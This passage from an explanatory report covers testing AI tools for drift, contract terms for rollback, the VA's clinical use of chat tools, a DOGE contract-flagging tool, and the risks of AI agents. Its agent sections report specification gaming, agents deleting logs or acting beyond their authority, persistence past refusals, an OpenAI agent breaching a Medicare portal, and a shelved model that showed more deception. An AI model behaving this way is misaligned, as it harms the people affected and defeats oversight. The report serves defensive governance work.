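If the office runs each version only once, it cannot tell which of the 16 changes came from the update. Random changes also make a real fall harder to detect, because they add to the total in McNemar's formula without adding to the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends starting with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference beyond noise.

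The office could then run each version five times on every claim, calculate the share of correct runs for each claim, and compare the versions claim by claim. It should not treat the results as 2,000 separate claims. That would make the result look far more certain than it is, because five runs of one claim give little information about other claims.

Kaplan also argues that testers who find no change should state how large a change they could have missed. If the recommendations on eight claims became wrong and those on eight others became right, measured accuracy would stay the same, but true accuracy could plausibly have fallen by up to about 2 percentage points. In an office that decides 10,000 claims a year, that is up to 200 more wrong recommendations.

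A single score can hide worse performance on one group of claims. If all 14 newly wrong claims concern mental health, the new version may be unusable for those claims and fine for the rest. Chishti and colleagues therefore suggest dividing tests by type of risk and setting a pass mark for each. They tried this on only 25 coding prompts, running each three to five times, and chose the pass marks by intuition. Small groups will also produce some false alarms, so the office should test a failed group further before rejecting the update.

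The test has to use the office's real settings. Many models can reason step by step before answering, and operators may turn this down to save money. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked normal even if three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The experiment used an artificial change to one small model, but it is a good reason to retest whenever someone changes the reasoning setting.

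A fixed set of claims also goes out of date. If the earnings limit changes, a model that still applies the old limit could score 95% against the old answers, so someone has to update the answers too. *RADE* recommends adding fresh claims to the fixed set at each test. The fixed claims show whether the tool has changed, and the fresh ones show whether it still suits the people now applying.

The office may learn the right answer to a new claim only after an appeal, or never. In the meantime, it can track how often caseworkers override the recommendation and how long they take, two of the signs that *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) suggests. Changes in these signs are only reasons to investigate, because fewer overrides could mean a better model or less careful caseworkers.

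### Notice, retesting and rollback in contracts

An office can run these tests before an update only if it knows the update is coming and can use both versions at once. The contract should therefore name the exact snapshot, bar the vendor from replacing it without notice, and keep both versions available during the notice period.

The notice period has to be long enough for people to check the test results. If checking a summary takes 15 minutes, checking 400 summaries from each of the two versions takes 200 hours, or five weeks for two people working half-time. Thirty days would be too short, while 90 would leave time to rewrite the prompt and test again. Urgent security fixes cannot wait that long, so the contract could let the supplier make them at once, provided it tells the office the same day and the office can suspend the tool until it has retested it.

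The contract should also list the changes that the supplier must report. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, would require disclosure. Behaviour that drifts past a set threshold would require updated documentation, and a large change in what the model can do or refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. They wrote the proposal for regulators and offer their thresholds only as examples, but an agency could write similar triggers into a contract. The agency would also need its own triggers for changes the supplier cannot see, such as a new law, a new edition of the manual or a reworded prompt. It would need to name the person who must order the retest.

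The contract may also need a clause that permits testing. Six of the nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had terms that banned benchmarking or could discourage it. An agency should have an explicit right to test the model, keep the results and share them with auditors and other agencies. It could also ask for proof of which version it is using. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that the version hasn't changed.

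To make rollback possible, the supplier has to keep the old version running for some months after the switch, and the office has to keep the prompt and documents that went with it. The office should practise rolling back before it needs to, since even OpenAI took about a day to restore its own model. Rolling back also brings back the old version's mistakes, so in the example, the two claims that the update had corrected would be wrong again.

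No contract with Anthropic could have protected an agency from the president's order. To withstand that kind of withdrawal, an agency needs either a second supplier's model that has already passed the same tests using a prompt written for it, or enough staff to do the work by hand.

Rollback does not correct decisions the office has already made. If the new version handled 2,000 claims before anyone noticed the fall, then at the rates in the example it would have given wrong recommendations on about 70 claims that the old version would have got right. The office could run all 2,000 through the old version and have caseworkers reopen the 80 or so where the recommendation differs, provided its records show which version handled each claim.

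## What happens when a general-purpose AI tool is used for high-stakes work?

Staff can start using an approved AI tool for more serious work without any change to the tool itself. A benefits office might give everyone a chat tool for drafting emails. One caseworker pastes in a claimant's file, asks for a summary and saves an afternoon. Colleagues borrow the prompt, and one of them adds a line asking whether the claimant still qualifies. The tool now influences decisions about people's income, but the office has bought nothing new, so nothing has prompted it to test the tool for that job.

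The best-documented case comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and about 1,200 clinics. In June 2026, its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), published an investigation into how clinical staff were using AI chat tools.

### Two chat tools and a scribe

VA lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patients' health information, according to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA built one of them, VA GPT, and the other is Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical information with a prompt, and the tool drafts text such as a visit note. The clinician can then copy the draft into the patient's health record, as VA OIG had warned in a preliminary memo in January, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

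VA had no way to measure how many clinicians did this. The inspectors got a partial view from an app two employees had built for sharing prompts with colleagues. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising care and six for other purposes. These counts do not measure how common clinical use was, because staff chose what to share and a single prompt may have produced thousands of notes or none. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff used the chat tools, but Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that the inspectors never gave that figure. The figure probably comes from adding up the active users of two online discussion sites.

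The clinicians broke no rule by using the tools this way. VA gave presentations on generative AI in health care and shared prompts for writing clinical notes with VA GPT, but one of its own AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". VA did not vet the prompts or check what they produced. This matters because Asgari and colleagues found that the same model could make many serious errors or very few, depending on its prompt.

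VA was also piloting a dedicated note-writing tool, Ambient AI Scribe. It classified the scribe as high-impact, which meant testing it before deployment, assessing its effects and monitoring it afterwards. VA did not apply those safeguards to the chat tools because it had not classified them as high-impact, although most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job to the scribe. A doctor could use the scribe while a colleague pasted a visit transcript into Copilot Chat. Either draft could end up in a patient's record, where a missing drug allergy would be equally dangerous.

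### The high-impact test

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum to federal agencies, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to government services, and human health and safety. The office presumes that some uses are high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the decision, including patient diagnosis and treatment, and deciding whether someone keeps a benefit. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must record this in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with the reasons. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

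Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use. The examples in the right-hand column show what each practice could involve for clinical notes and are not part of the memorandum.

| Minimum practice | Example for AI-drafted clinical notes |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Compare drafts with transcripts of sample visits |
| Impact assessment | State the purpose and risks, get an independent review, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
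| Ongoing monitoring | Check a sample of notes every month and after each model update |
| Training | Show clinicians the errors this particular tool makes |
| Human oversight | Have a clinician approve each note, and give someone the power to switch the tool off |
| Remedies or appeals | Let patients ask a person to review a decision that relied on a note |
| Feedback from users and the public | Add a button for reporting a bad draft |

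Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. But a pilot can go ahead without all of them if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

VA's list of its AI uses for 2025 has 367 entries, 215 of them high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. The list has a category for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, and VA put nothing in it. It therefore seems more likely that VA never assessed whether the clinical use of its chat tools was high-impact than that it did so and found a reason to exempt it.

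The test is about how people use an output, but VA applied it to products. This works for the scribe, which has one main use. A chat tool has many uses, most of them routine. More than 50,000 VA personnel use commercial AI products for work such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and writing software, according to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026). An official who classifies such a product by its typical use will reasonably conclude that it is low-risk. If a clinician later uses it to write up a patient's visit, the product keeps its low-risk label, because there is no new purchase or launch to prompt a review.

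M-25-21 treats a significant change in an AI tool's purpose as a "significant modification" that can make earlier evaluations misleading, and it lists inappropriate repurposing among the sources of risk. But someone has to notice the change before these provisions can help, and VA was not tracking clinical use.

VA's best defence is that the tool's output is not a "principal basis" for decisions about care. After the January memo, an official told Nextgov that "clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make those decisions. A draft note is not a treatment decision, and the budget office accepts that AI can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it. But the same is true of the scribe, whose drafts clinicians also review, and VA classified the scribe as high-impact. However the test is read, it is hard to justify classifying two tools differently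 when they write the same kind of note.

The inspectors similarly argued that their own use of Copilot Chat was not high-impact, because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. They had used it to review interview transcripts and other evidence, then checked its output against the originals. Their argument is more convincing because they were judging a particular use, with its own checks, and not the product as a whole.

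### Why the search engine comparison fails

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. The inspectors called the comparison flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text, such as a record of a patient's visit.

A doctor who searches for a drug's maximum dose finds a page that somebody wrote, and can judge whether the publisher is reliable. An AI-drafted visit note has no publisher to judge, so the doctor has to check it against the transcript or their own memory of the visit, and also consider what it leaves out.

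The comparison was also odd because neither tool could search the web at the time of the review, so their information was out of date. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat. That may improve its answers to medical questions, but it also adds web pages written by strangers to the prompt, and those pages could contain planted instructions.

Clinicians should read what they sign, but even a careful clinician cannot measure how often a tool goes wrong. If a tool left an allergy out of one note in 200, a doctor who wrote ten notes a day would encounter the error about once a month and might take it for a fluke. Across 1,000 such doctors, it would happen 50 times a day. Only the department could see that pattern, and it would have to collect the errors to do so.

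### No mention of AI in the safety reports

VA records medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which it shares with the military's health agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

This offers little reassurance because the system had no category for AI errors, and VA could not identify which records AI had helped to write. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify a report by what happened to the patient and never record that AI was involved. If a faulty AI note led to a patient receiving the wrong dose, the report might describe only a medication error.

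For an AI error to appear in the inspectors' search, someone had to notice the mistake, realise that AI had drafted the note, file a report and mention AI in it. In a hypothetical case, AI-drafted notes cause 100 harmful errors, and staff notice 50 of them but know that AI was involved in only ten. If each of those ten is reported, and each report has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning AI, the search would find one report on average and none about 35% of the time.

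The absence of any report mentioning AI is suspicious. The inspectors searched for any mention of AI, so they would also have found a near miss involving the scribe or an AI tool that helps read scans. Given the error rates researchers have measured in AI-written notes, AI probably contributed to at least one near miss and the reports left it out.

In 2025 the National Center for Patient Safety asked for AI to be added to the system's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. In January 2026 Inspector General Cheryl Mason said that each VA medical professional was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem, according to WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns*. After the January memo, the center planned to add an AI category and to teach staff to recognise AI-related events. A category makes it easier to mention AI in a report, but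 a nurse who finds a mistake in a note may not know that AI wrote it unless the note is labelled.

### The case for fast access

VA's leaders told the inspectors that they had prioritized rapid access to the chat tools over safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". They had support from the White House. M-25-21 tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", and in announcing it, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025).

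Delaying AI tools also has drawbacks. Kimberly McManus, the VA's acting chief AI officer, said in September that a VA study found general-purpose AI tools saved employees about six hours a week, according to MeriTalk's *VA Plans New AI Tools to Cut Administrative Burden*. She also said that 80% of users reported being better able to devote time to veterans. If the six-hour figure is right, 1,000 clinicians who had to wait six months for the tools would miss out on about 156,000 hours of saved time. The figure may overstate how much time chat tools save, because MeriTalk counts dictation technology among the general-purpose tools. Staff may also use unapproved tools, which are harder to monitor, if their department offers no approved one.

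But M-25-21 also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. It lets agencies move decisions about risk down to the "lowest appropriate level", meaning trained and accountable officials who can assess a use and accept its risk. By emphasizing user responsibility, VA moved much of the burden further down, to clinicians who had no test results.

Some safeguards would also have taken fairly little staff time. The inspectors suggested an organised approach to refining prompts and testing their error rates. VA could have tried each of the 56 shared note-writing prompts on 25 sample visits and kept the best few. At 15 minutes a note, checking the 1,400 notes would have taken 350 hours, roughly the time VA estimates 60 employees save in a week. Staff could have kept using the chat tools for ordinary work during the testing.

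VA's health service replied to the inspectors in May 2026. It agreed in principle to define which clinical uses are permissible, and agreed outright to evaluate whether the chat tools need the scribe's safeguards and to add AI risks to its patient safety programmes. It aims to do all three by April 2027. Its plan calls for testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training when staff use general-purpose tools "in clinical contexts", which would finally base the safeguards on how a tool is used. The plan's penalties for inappropriate use could deter careless work, but they could also discourage clinicians from reporting an error in a note if doing so would reveal how they wrote it.

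The target date for the guidance is 15 months after the first warning, and some of the people involved have changed. VA's chief technology and AI officer announced his departure in March, and the under secretary who signed the reply resigned in July, according to Bureaucracy Times. Meanwhile, VA is planning more tools of the same general kind. ExecutiveGov's *VA Seeks Input on Enterprise AI Support Services* reports that in September the department sought advice on supporting a department-wide AI product, including custom assistants and agents and training for clinical staff. VA expected to invite bids for the support work as early as October, six months before the guidance is due.

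### A tool for choosing which contracts to cancel

A general-purpose model can be put to high-stakes work within days. On 17 March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. By the next day he had written a program, with AI's help, that used a language model to pick out contracts VA could cancel, which he labelled "munchable". ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and published an investigation in June 2025.

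Lavingia was working under a presidential order that gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. By his count, VA had 90,000, too many to read by hand in that time. He used an older OpenAI model because VA already had a contract for it. As with the chat tools, a new and more serious use required no new purchase.

The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, a few pages that often contained little detail. The model first extracted facts such as the contract's value, then judged whether VA needed the contract. Lavingia's prompt instructed the model to spare "direct patient care" but did not explain how VA works or which contracts the law requires. ProPublica found that he had corrected past mistakes only where the model failed to flag a contract, which would have pushed it towards flagging more.

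The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were in public databases. It flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed" from patient care. For a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, it recorded every field as "not found". It then treated the missing information as grounds for cancellation, labelling the contract "munchable" because there was no evidence of essential medical work.

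ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The overlap does not prove that VA cancelled them because of the tool. Lavingia said he gave the list to VA employees, who corrected the errors in the contract values, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". He also said he would never recommend that anyone "run my code and do what it says". ProPublica reported that VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by staff, including specialists responsible for the contracts. But many employees told its reporters that they could not see who made the final decisions.

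VA was already rushing its contract reviews before Lavingia arrived. On 21 February 2025 officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026), which describes a later inspector general review. Four days later, VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations before some reviews were finished. The inspector general found that VA had procedures for reviewing contracts and that its contracting officials generally followed federal purchasing rules. VA permanently terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions the inspector general examined, and it terminated but later reinstated another 100.

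Nearly one in five terminations was reversed, but those figures do not separate contracts the AI flagged from contracts people chose without it. M-25-21 came out about two weeks after Lavingia wrote the program. Whether such a tool would count as high-impact under that memo depends on how heavily officials relied on its list, which is unclear from the public accounts.

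## When do AI agents do more than they were asked or allowed to do?

An AI agent picks its own steps, so it can go beyond its task without anyone choosing that. This differs from the Department of Veterans Affairs case, where people chose to use a general-purpose model for serious work. Suppose the benefits office tells an agent to clear its overdue claim reviews, and the agent closes the claims of everyone whose payslips are late. That clears the overdue reviews, but it also ends people's benefits, which nobody asked the agent to do.

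An agent works in a loop. The software around the language model gives it the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or updating a database entry. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. A tester cannot read the steps in advance because they don't exist until the agent runs. But each request is only text until the software acts on it, so the software can block it.

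### Loosely stated goals

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It gives the example of an agent that is meant to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because installing them requires a restart. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

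A technician would know that security matters more than a few minutes' interruption. Language models have learned much of this common sense from their training, but they haven't learned an office's own customs. If caseworkers always call a claimant before closing a claim, and nobody has put that in the prompt, the agent has no reason to call. The six agencies recommend adding explicit "do-not-do" rules to the goal, but these help only with shortcuts that someone anticipated.

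Specification gaming, where an AI pursues a goal in a way its user did not intend, has already affected a member of the public. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The user had not explicitly approved this, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). If an AI agent removed someone from a council's housing list in the same way, that person could miss out on a home.

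### Access wider than the task

The six agencies describe an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. A malicious actor later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, which lets the actor change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted agent using its normal permissions.

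In another of their scenarios, an agent installs software updates on an organisation's devices and can change files almost anywhere on them. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record network traffic and could help investigators trace an intruder. The insider has no authority over those logs, but the agent has permission to delete them and does so.

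Both of the agencies' scenarios are hypothetical and involve someone with bad intentions, but an honest request could do the same damage. For example, if a device had no room for the update, the patching agent might delete the logs to free space.

In the second scenario, the agent's technical permissions allowed the deletion but the organisation's rules did not. An agent can overreach whenever its permissions let it do more than it is authorised to do. A vague goal, an improper request or an instruction planted in a document can then lead it to take an unauthorised action.

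AI agents can often do much more than they were asked or allowed to do, because the easiest way to set one up is to let it use an employee's login. A caseworker's login may open 200,000 files, since any claimant might call. Training, professional habits and the threat of dismissal keep most caseworkers from browsing through them. An agent with the same login can open them all, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it.

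### Persistence after a refusal

When a database refuses a request from conventional software, the program stops or does whatever its programmer wrote for that situation. When it refuses a request from an agent, the refusal is added to the model's prompt as more text, and the model writes another request. This is often useful, for example when a page of the benefits manual has moved and the agent can look for it elsewhere. Developers also reward agents during training for completing tasks, which can favour models that keep trying.

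When a system blocks an AI agent, the cause may be a technical fault or a deliberate restriction. An "access denied" message, for example, could mean that a password has expired or that the agent isn't allowed to see the record. A new caseworker would probably ask a manager, but an agent might try another way to get the same record.

Rare behavior can still matter in a large office. If an agent handled 40,000 claims a year and met a refusal in 5% of them, it would meet 2,000 refusals. If it tried an unapproved way around one in every 200 refusals, it would make about ten such attempts a year.

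### Trust between agents

Offices may divide work among several agents. At the benefits office, one agent could read the evidence, a second could update payments and a third could write to claimants. If the first agent reports that a claimant no longer qualifies, the second may stop the payment and the third may send the letter. Each has used only its own permissions, but together they have ended a claim without involving the caseworker who has the authority to end it.

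An agent's real power therefore includes anything that other agents will do at its request. The evidence-reading agent cannot stop a payment itself, but it can get one stopped if the payments agent acts on its messages without checking them. In the procurement scenario, other agents trusted the purchasing agent in this way. The six agencies also describe overloaded agents producing false outputs that the next agents in the chain accept as true.

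The same thing can happen between organisations, for example if a claimant's AI assistant deals with the benefits office's agent. The first publication from Australia's AI Safety Institute, a study by the Gradient Institute, is about this problem, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The office can set its own agents' permissions, but it has no control over the claimant's assistant.

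### Agents on government websites

The clearest real cases of persistence come from 2026, when agents run by people outside government were looking for information on government websites.

The most serious case was in Australia. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Instead, it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent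 hacking a government website.

OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian sites.

| Australian body | What OpenAI's agents obtained | What they did not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; the agent also ran commands and wrote files | Individual patient or client records |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Settings, job records and logs, and information about the website | Individuals' crime records |
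| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | Medical records or identifiable survey answers |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public | Anything behind the access controls it tried to bypass |

In the Victorian case, OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. The company later added a New South Wales fire-history service to its list, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

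Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent that breached a Medicare health data portal had met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer", according to Hindustan Times' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached Medicare health data portal*, though the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the site held only aggregated data. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledged that the access was unauthorised and apologised for its handling of the response.

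Documents released in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI did not tell Services Australia about the breach until 10 September, 83 days after the agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and that agency staff first saw the message the next afternoon. In the email, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but by the end of September it was saying that the model had retrieved some.

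On 30 September, Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, reported "two rudimentary and failed hacking attempts" on North American government sites, as quoted in Anews' *AI agents attempted to hack US and Canadian government websites, researchers say* (2026). One targeted the US Department of Education's civil rights data site. Fadilpašić's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) reports that agents sent the department more than 200,000 requests on 17 June. The department received notice on 25 September, and there was no sign of impact. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports that most of the traffic seemed to come from ordinary research tasks.

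The other attempt targeted Library and Archives Canada, where agents were apparently searching for historical records. Portugal's national web archive captured 899 requests to the Canadian site on 28 May and 9 June, some of which were failed hacking attempts. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it had no indication of a compromise, according to Business Standard's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website*.

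Transluce found less serious activity on other US sites, including those of the White House, the Justice Department and agencies in five states. AI agents there used what Transluce called aggressive tactics short of hacking, and sometimes broke the sites' usage policies. Transluce found no case in its data where an agent obtained non-public information.

It is not certain whose agents all of these were. Transluce linked some of the activity to groups of agents it had previously associated with OpenAI. The Canadian attempts resembled that earlier activity, but Transluce did not confidently attribute them to the company. OpenAI has acknowledged unexpected activity by its agents on several US sites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and said it found no evidence that they accessed non-public information there. Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents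 tried to break into a government website* paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the US activity was mostly routine tasks that went past a poorly defined limit.

In November Australia's government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. It plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to create an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

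### From targets to operators

The Medicare breach shows that an agent can break into a system while answering a harmless question, without a malicious user or a planted instruction. An agency can't assume that its own agent will stay within bounds just because the task is harmless. The government didn't detect the breach for almost three months, and Albanese said investigators would look into why.

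We can learn much less from the OpenAI incident about how often an agency's agent would do the same. OpenAI's model was experimental and lacked some of the usual safeguards, whereas an agency would normally use a released model on a narrower set of tasks. The company found the incident in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the known cases are a tiny fraction of those runs, even if the review missed many.

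An agency's own agent could in one respect be harder to control than the Medicare agent, which started outside and had to get past blocks. An agent with a caseworker's login would start inside and meet few of them, and its misuse of a file might look like ordinary casework. The six agencies' scenarios illustrate this danger but are invented, and neither they nor the website incidents show how often it occurs.

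### Testing for overreach

Developers test for overreach. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is encouraging, but the test results show that an agency cannot expect every new model to keep to its task better than the last.

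An agency might look to public benchmarks for a second opinion. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, using a language model to help classify them, and found no benchmark that met all its criteria. The tasks had to be realistic, and either be ones that government bodies actually perform or face the same legal demands. They also had to form a connected process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and the benchmark had to report cost and fairness as well as success. The largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in what the benchmarks measured.

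That result is slightly less damning than it sounds, because the researchers set out an ideal and deliberately ignored how hard it would be to build. A benchmark that failed on cost could still give an agency useful information about errors. But the requirement for a connected process matters a great deal for overreach, because an agent tested only on calculating a claimant's earnings has no chance to close the claim afterwards. Success rates can also mislead. The agent that disabled security updates would get a perfect score on a test that measured only uptime.

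The benefits office could run its own test on a copy of its systems with no connection to live payments. Some of the cases should have no permitted solution, so that the agent should stop and ask a caseworker. The office would count every forbidden action the agent attempted, including those the software blocked. If the agent attempted none in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 400 out of 40,000 claims a year. The six agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The office therefore needs limits that work even if its test missed something.

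### Low-risk tasks only

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped, which may be safer than giving it to an agent.

AI Answers, a Canadian trial covering ten federal institutions, fits this advice. The Government of Canada (2025) describes it as a system of agents that searches for and downloads government web pages to answer the public's questions. The system blocks questions that contain personal identifying information, according to the Canadian Digital Service (2025). It holds no claimants' files that it could disclose and cannot stop payments, but a wrong answer could still mislead someone about a benefit.

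Taken literally, the advice would rule out most of what a benefits office might want from an agent. A disability file is sensitive even if the agent only reads it, and stopping a payment is not low-risk. Orrell (2026), in the newsletter *The Daily Scrape*, cites a survey in which more than half of US federal agencies were planning pilots with agents. Those plans are hard to compare with the advice because little is public about what the agents would do. Some of the pilots may be as harmless as Canada's.

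The guidance suggests that organisations already use agents in riskier ways than it advises. It opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". It also includes controls for high-stakes actions, which an organisation following the low-risk rule would rarely need, so the agencies seem to expect many organisations to go beyond their advice. They advise caution because security practices and tests for agents are still immature. Until that changes, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

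### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or system only the access its task requires. The benefits office could let an agent that checks payslips read only those in the claim it is working on, and end that access when the check is done. Conventional software would enforce these limits, just as it should guard against planted instructions.

The six agencies recommend checking permissions at every request, not only at the start. A yearly review would also have helped in the procurement scenario, where nobody had looked at the agent's access after launch. The agencies also advise giving each agent its own identity, so that its actions are not logged under a caseworker's name, and barring agents from changing their own permissions. The patching agent could still install software but could no longer alter logs, which the organisation should store where the agent cannot write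 to them.

An agent can get past its permissions if the software that enforces them has a flaw. OpenAI's agent had no permission to enter the private part of the Medicare site, but it got in anyway. So the office should also keep the agent off any network it does not need, so that it cannot, for example, reach the payments server and exploit a flaw there.

Tight limits make the agent stop more often, and staff will want to widen its access to save time, which is how the procurement agent got so much access. The agencies suggest starting with little access and adding more in stages as evidence builds up. For that to work, someone must also be willing to take access away.

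### Approval before irreversible steps

When a task needs a power that would be dangerous to use wrongly, the office can let the agent prepare the action and have a person approve it before the software carries it out. The six agencies insist that the designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. An agent that has misread its task might also misjudge whether to ask.

If an agent takes 20 steps on each of 160 claims a day, someone would have to approve 3,200 steps a day, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The agencies advise sorting actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. The benefits office might sort them like this.

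| Action | Agent's permission | Approval | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a payslip | Current claim only | None | Nothing to reverse, but a disclosure is permanent |
| Draft a letter | Drafts folder only | Caseworker sends it | Delete the draft |
| Correct an address | That field only | None if it matches the claimant's form | Restore the old address |
| Stop a payment | Propose only | Caseworker with authority over the claim | Pay the arrears, though the rent may already be late |
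| Delete a log | None | Outside the agent's task | May be impossible to restore |

Several steps that look harmless can together have a serious result. Suppose the agent changes a claimant's address wrongly. A routine letter asking for a payslip within 14 days then goes to the wrong house, and the claim closes when no payslip arrives. Either step alone would be easy to put right. The office should therefore require approval for any closure, whichever steps led to it, and show the approver any recent changes to the claim.

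### Rollback

To make an agent's work reversible, the software has to save the old value before each change, along with the time and the agent's identity. The agent must not be able to alter or delete those records. If the patching agent deletes them, the organisation may lose the evidence it needs to repair the rest of the damage.

A busy office can rarely undo an agent's changes by restoring everything from last month's backup. If the agent entered a wrong address on 3 March and the claimant corrected it on 20 March, restoring the original address would overwrite the correction. The office has to reverse the agent's changes one by one and check whether anyone has edited the same record since.

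The longer an agent's overreach goes unnoticed, the more changes must be reversed. An agent that makes 500 changes a day, 2% of them outside its task, would leave ten to reverse after one day and 830 after 83 days, the time it took Services Australia to hear about the Medicare breach. A daily cap on changes would reduce that number, as would an automatic pause when the agent's requests start being refused unusually often.

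A rollback cannot undo sending a letter or disclosing information outside the agency. For some of these actions, a delay works better. If the software holds the agent's outgoing letters until the next morning, a caseworker who notices a mistake that afternoon can still cancel them.

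## Does human review catch the errors?

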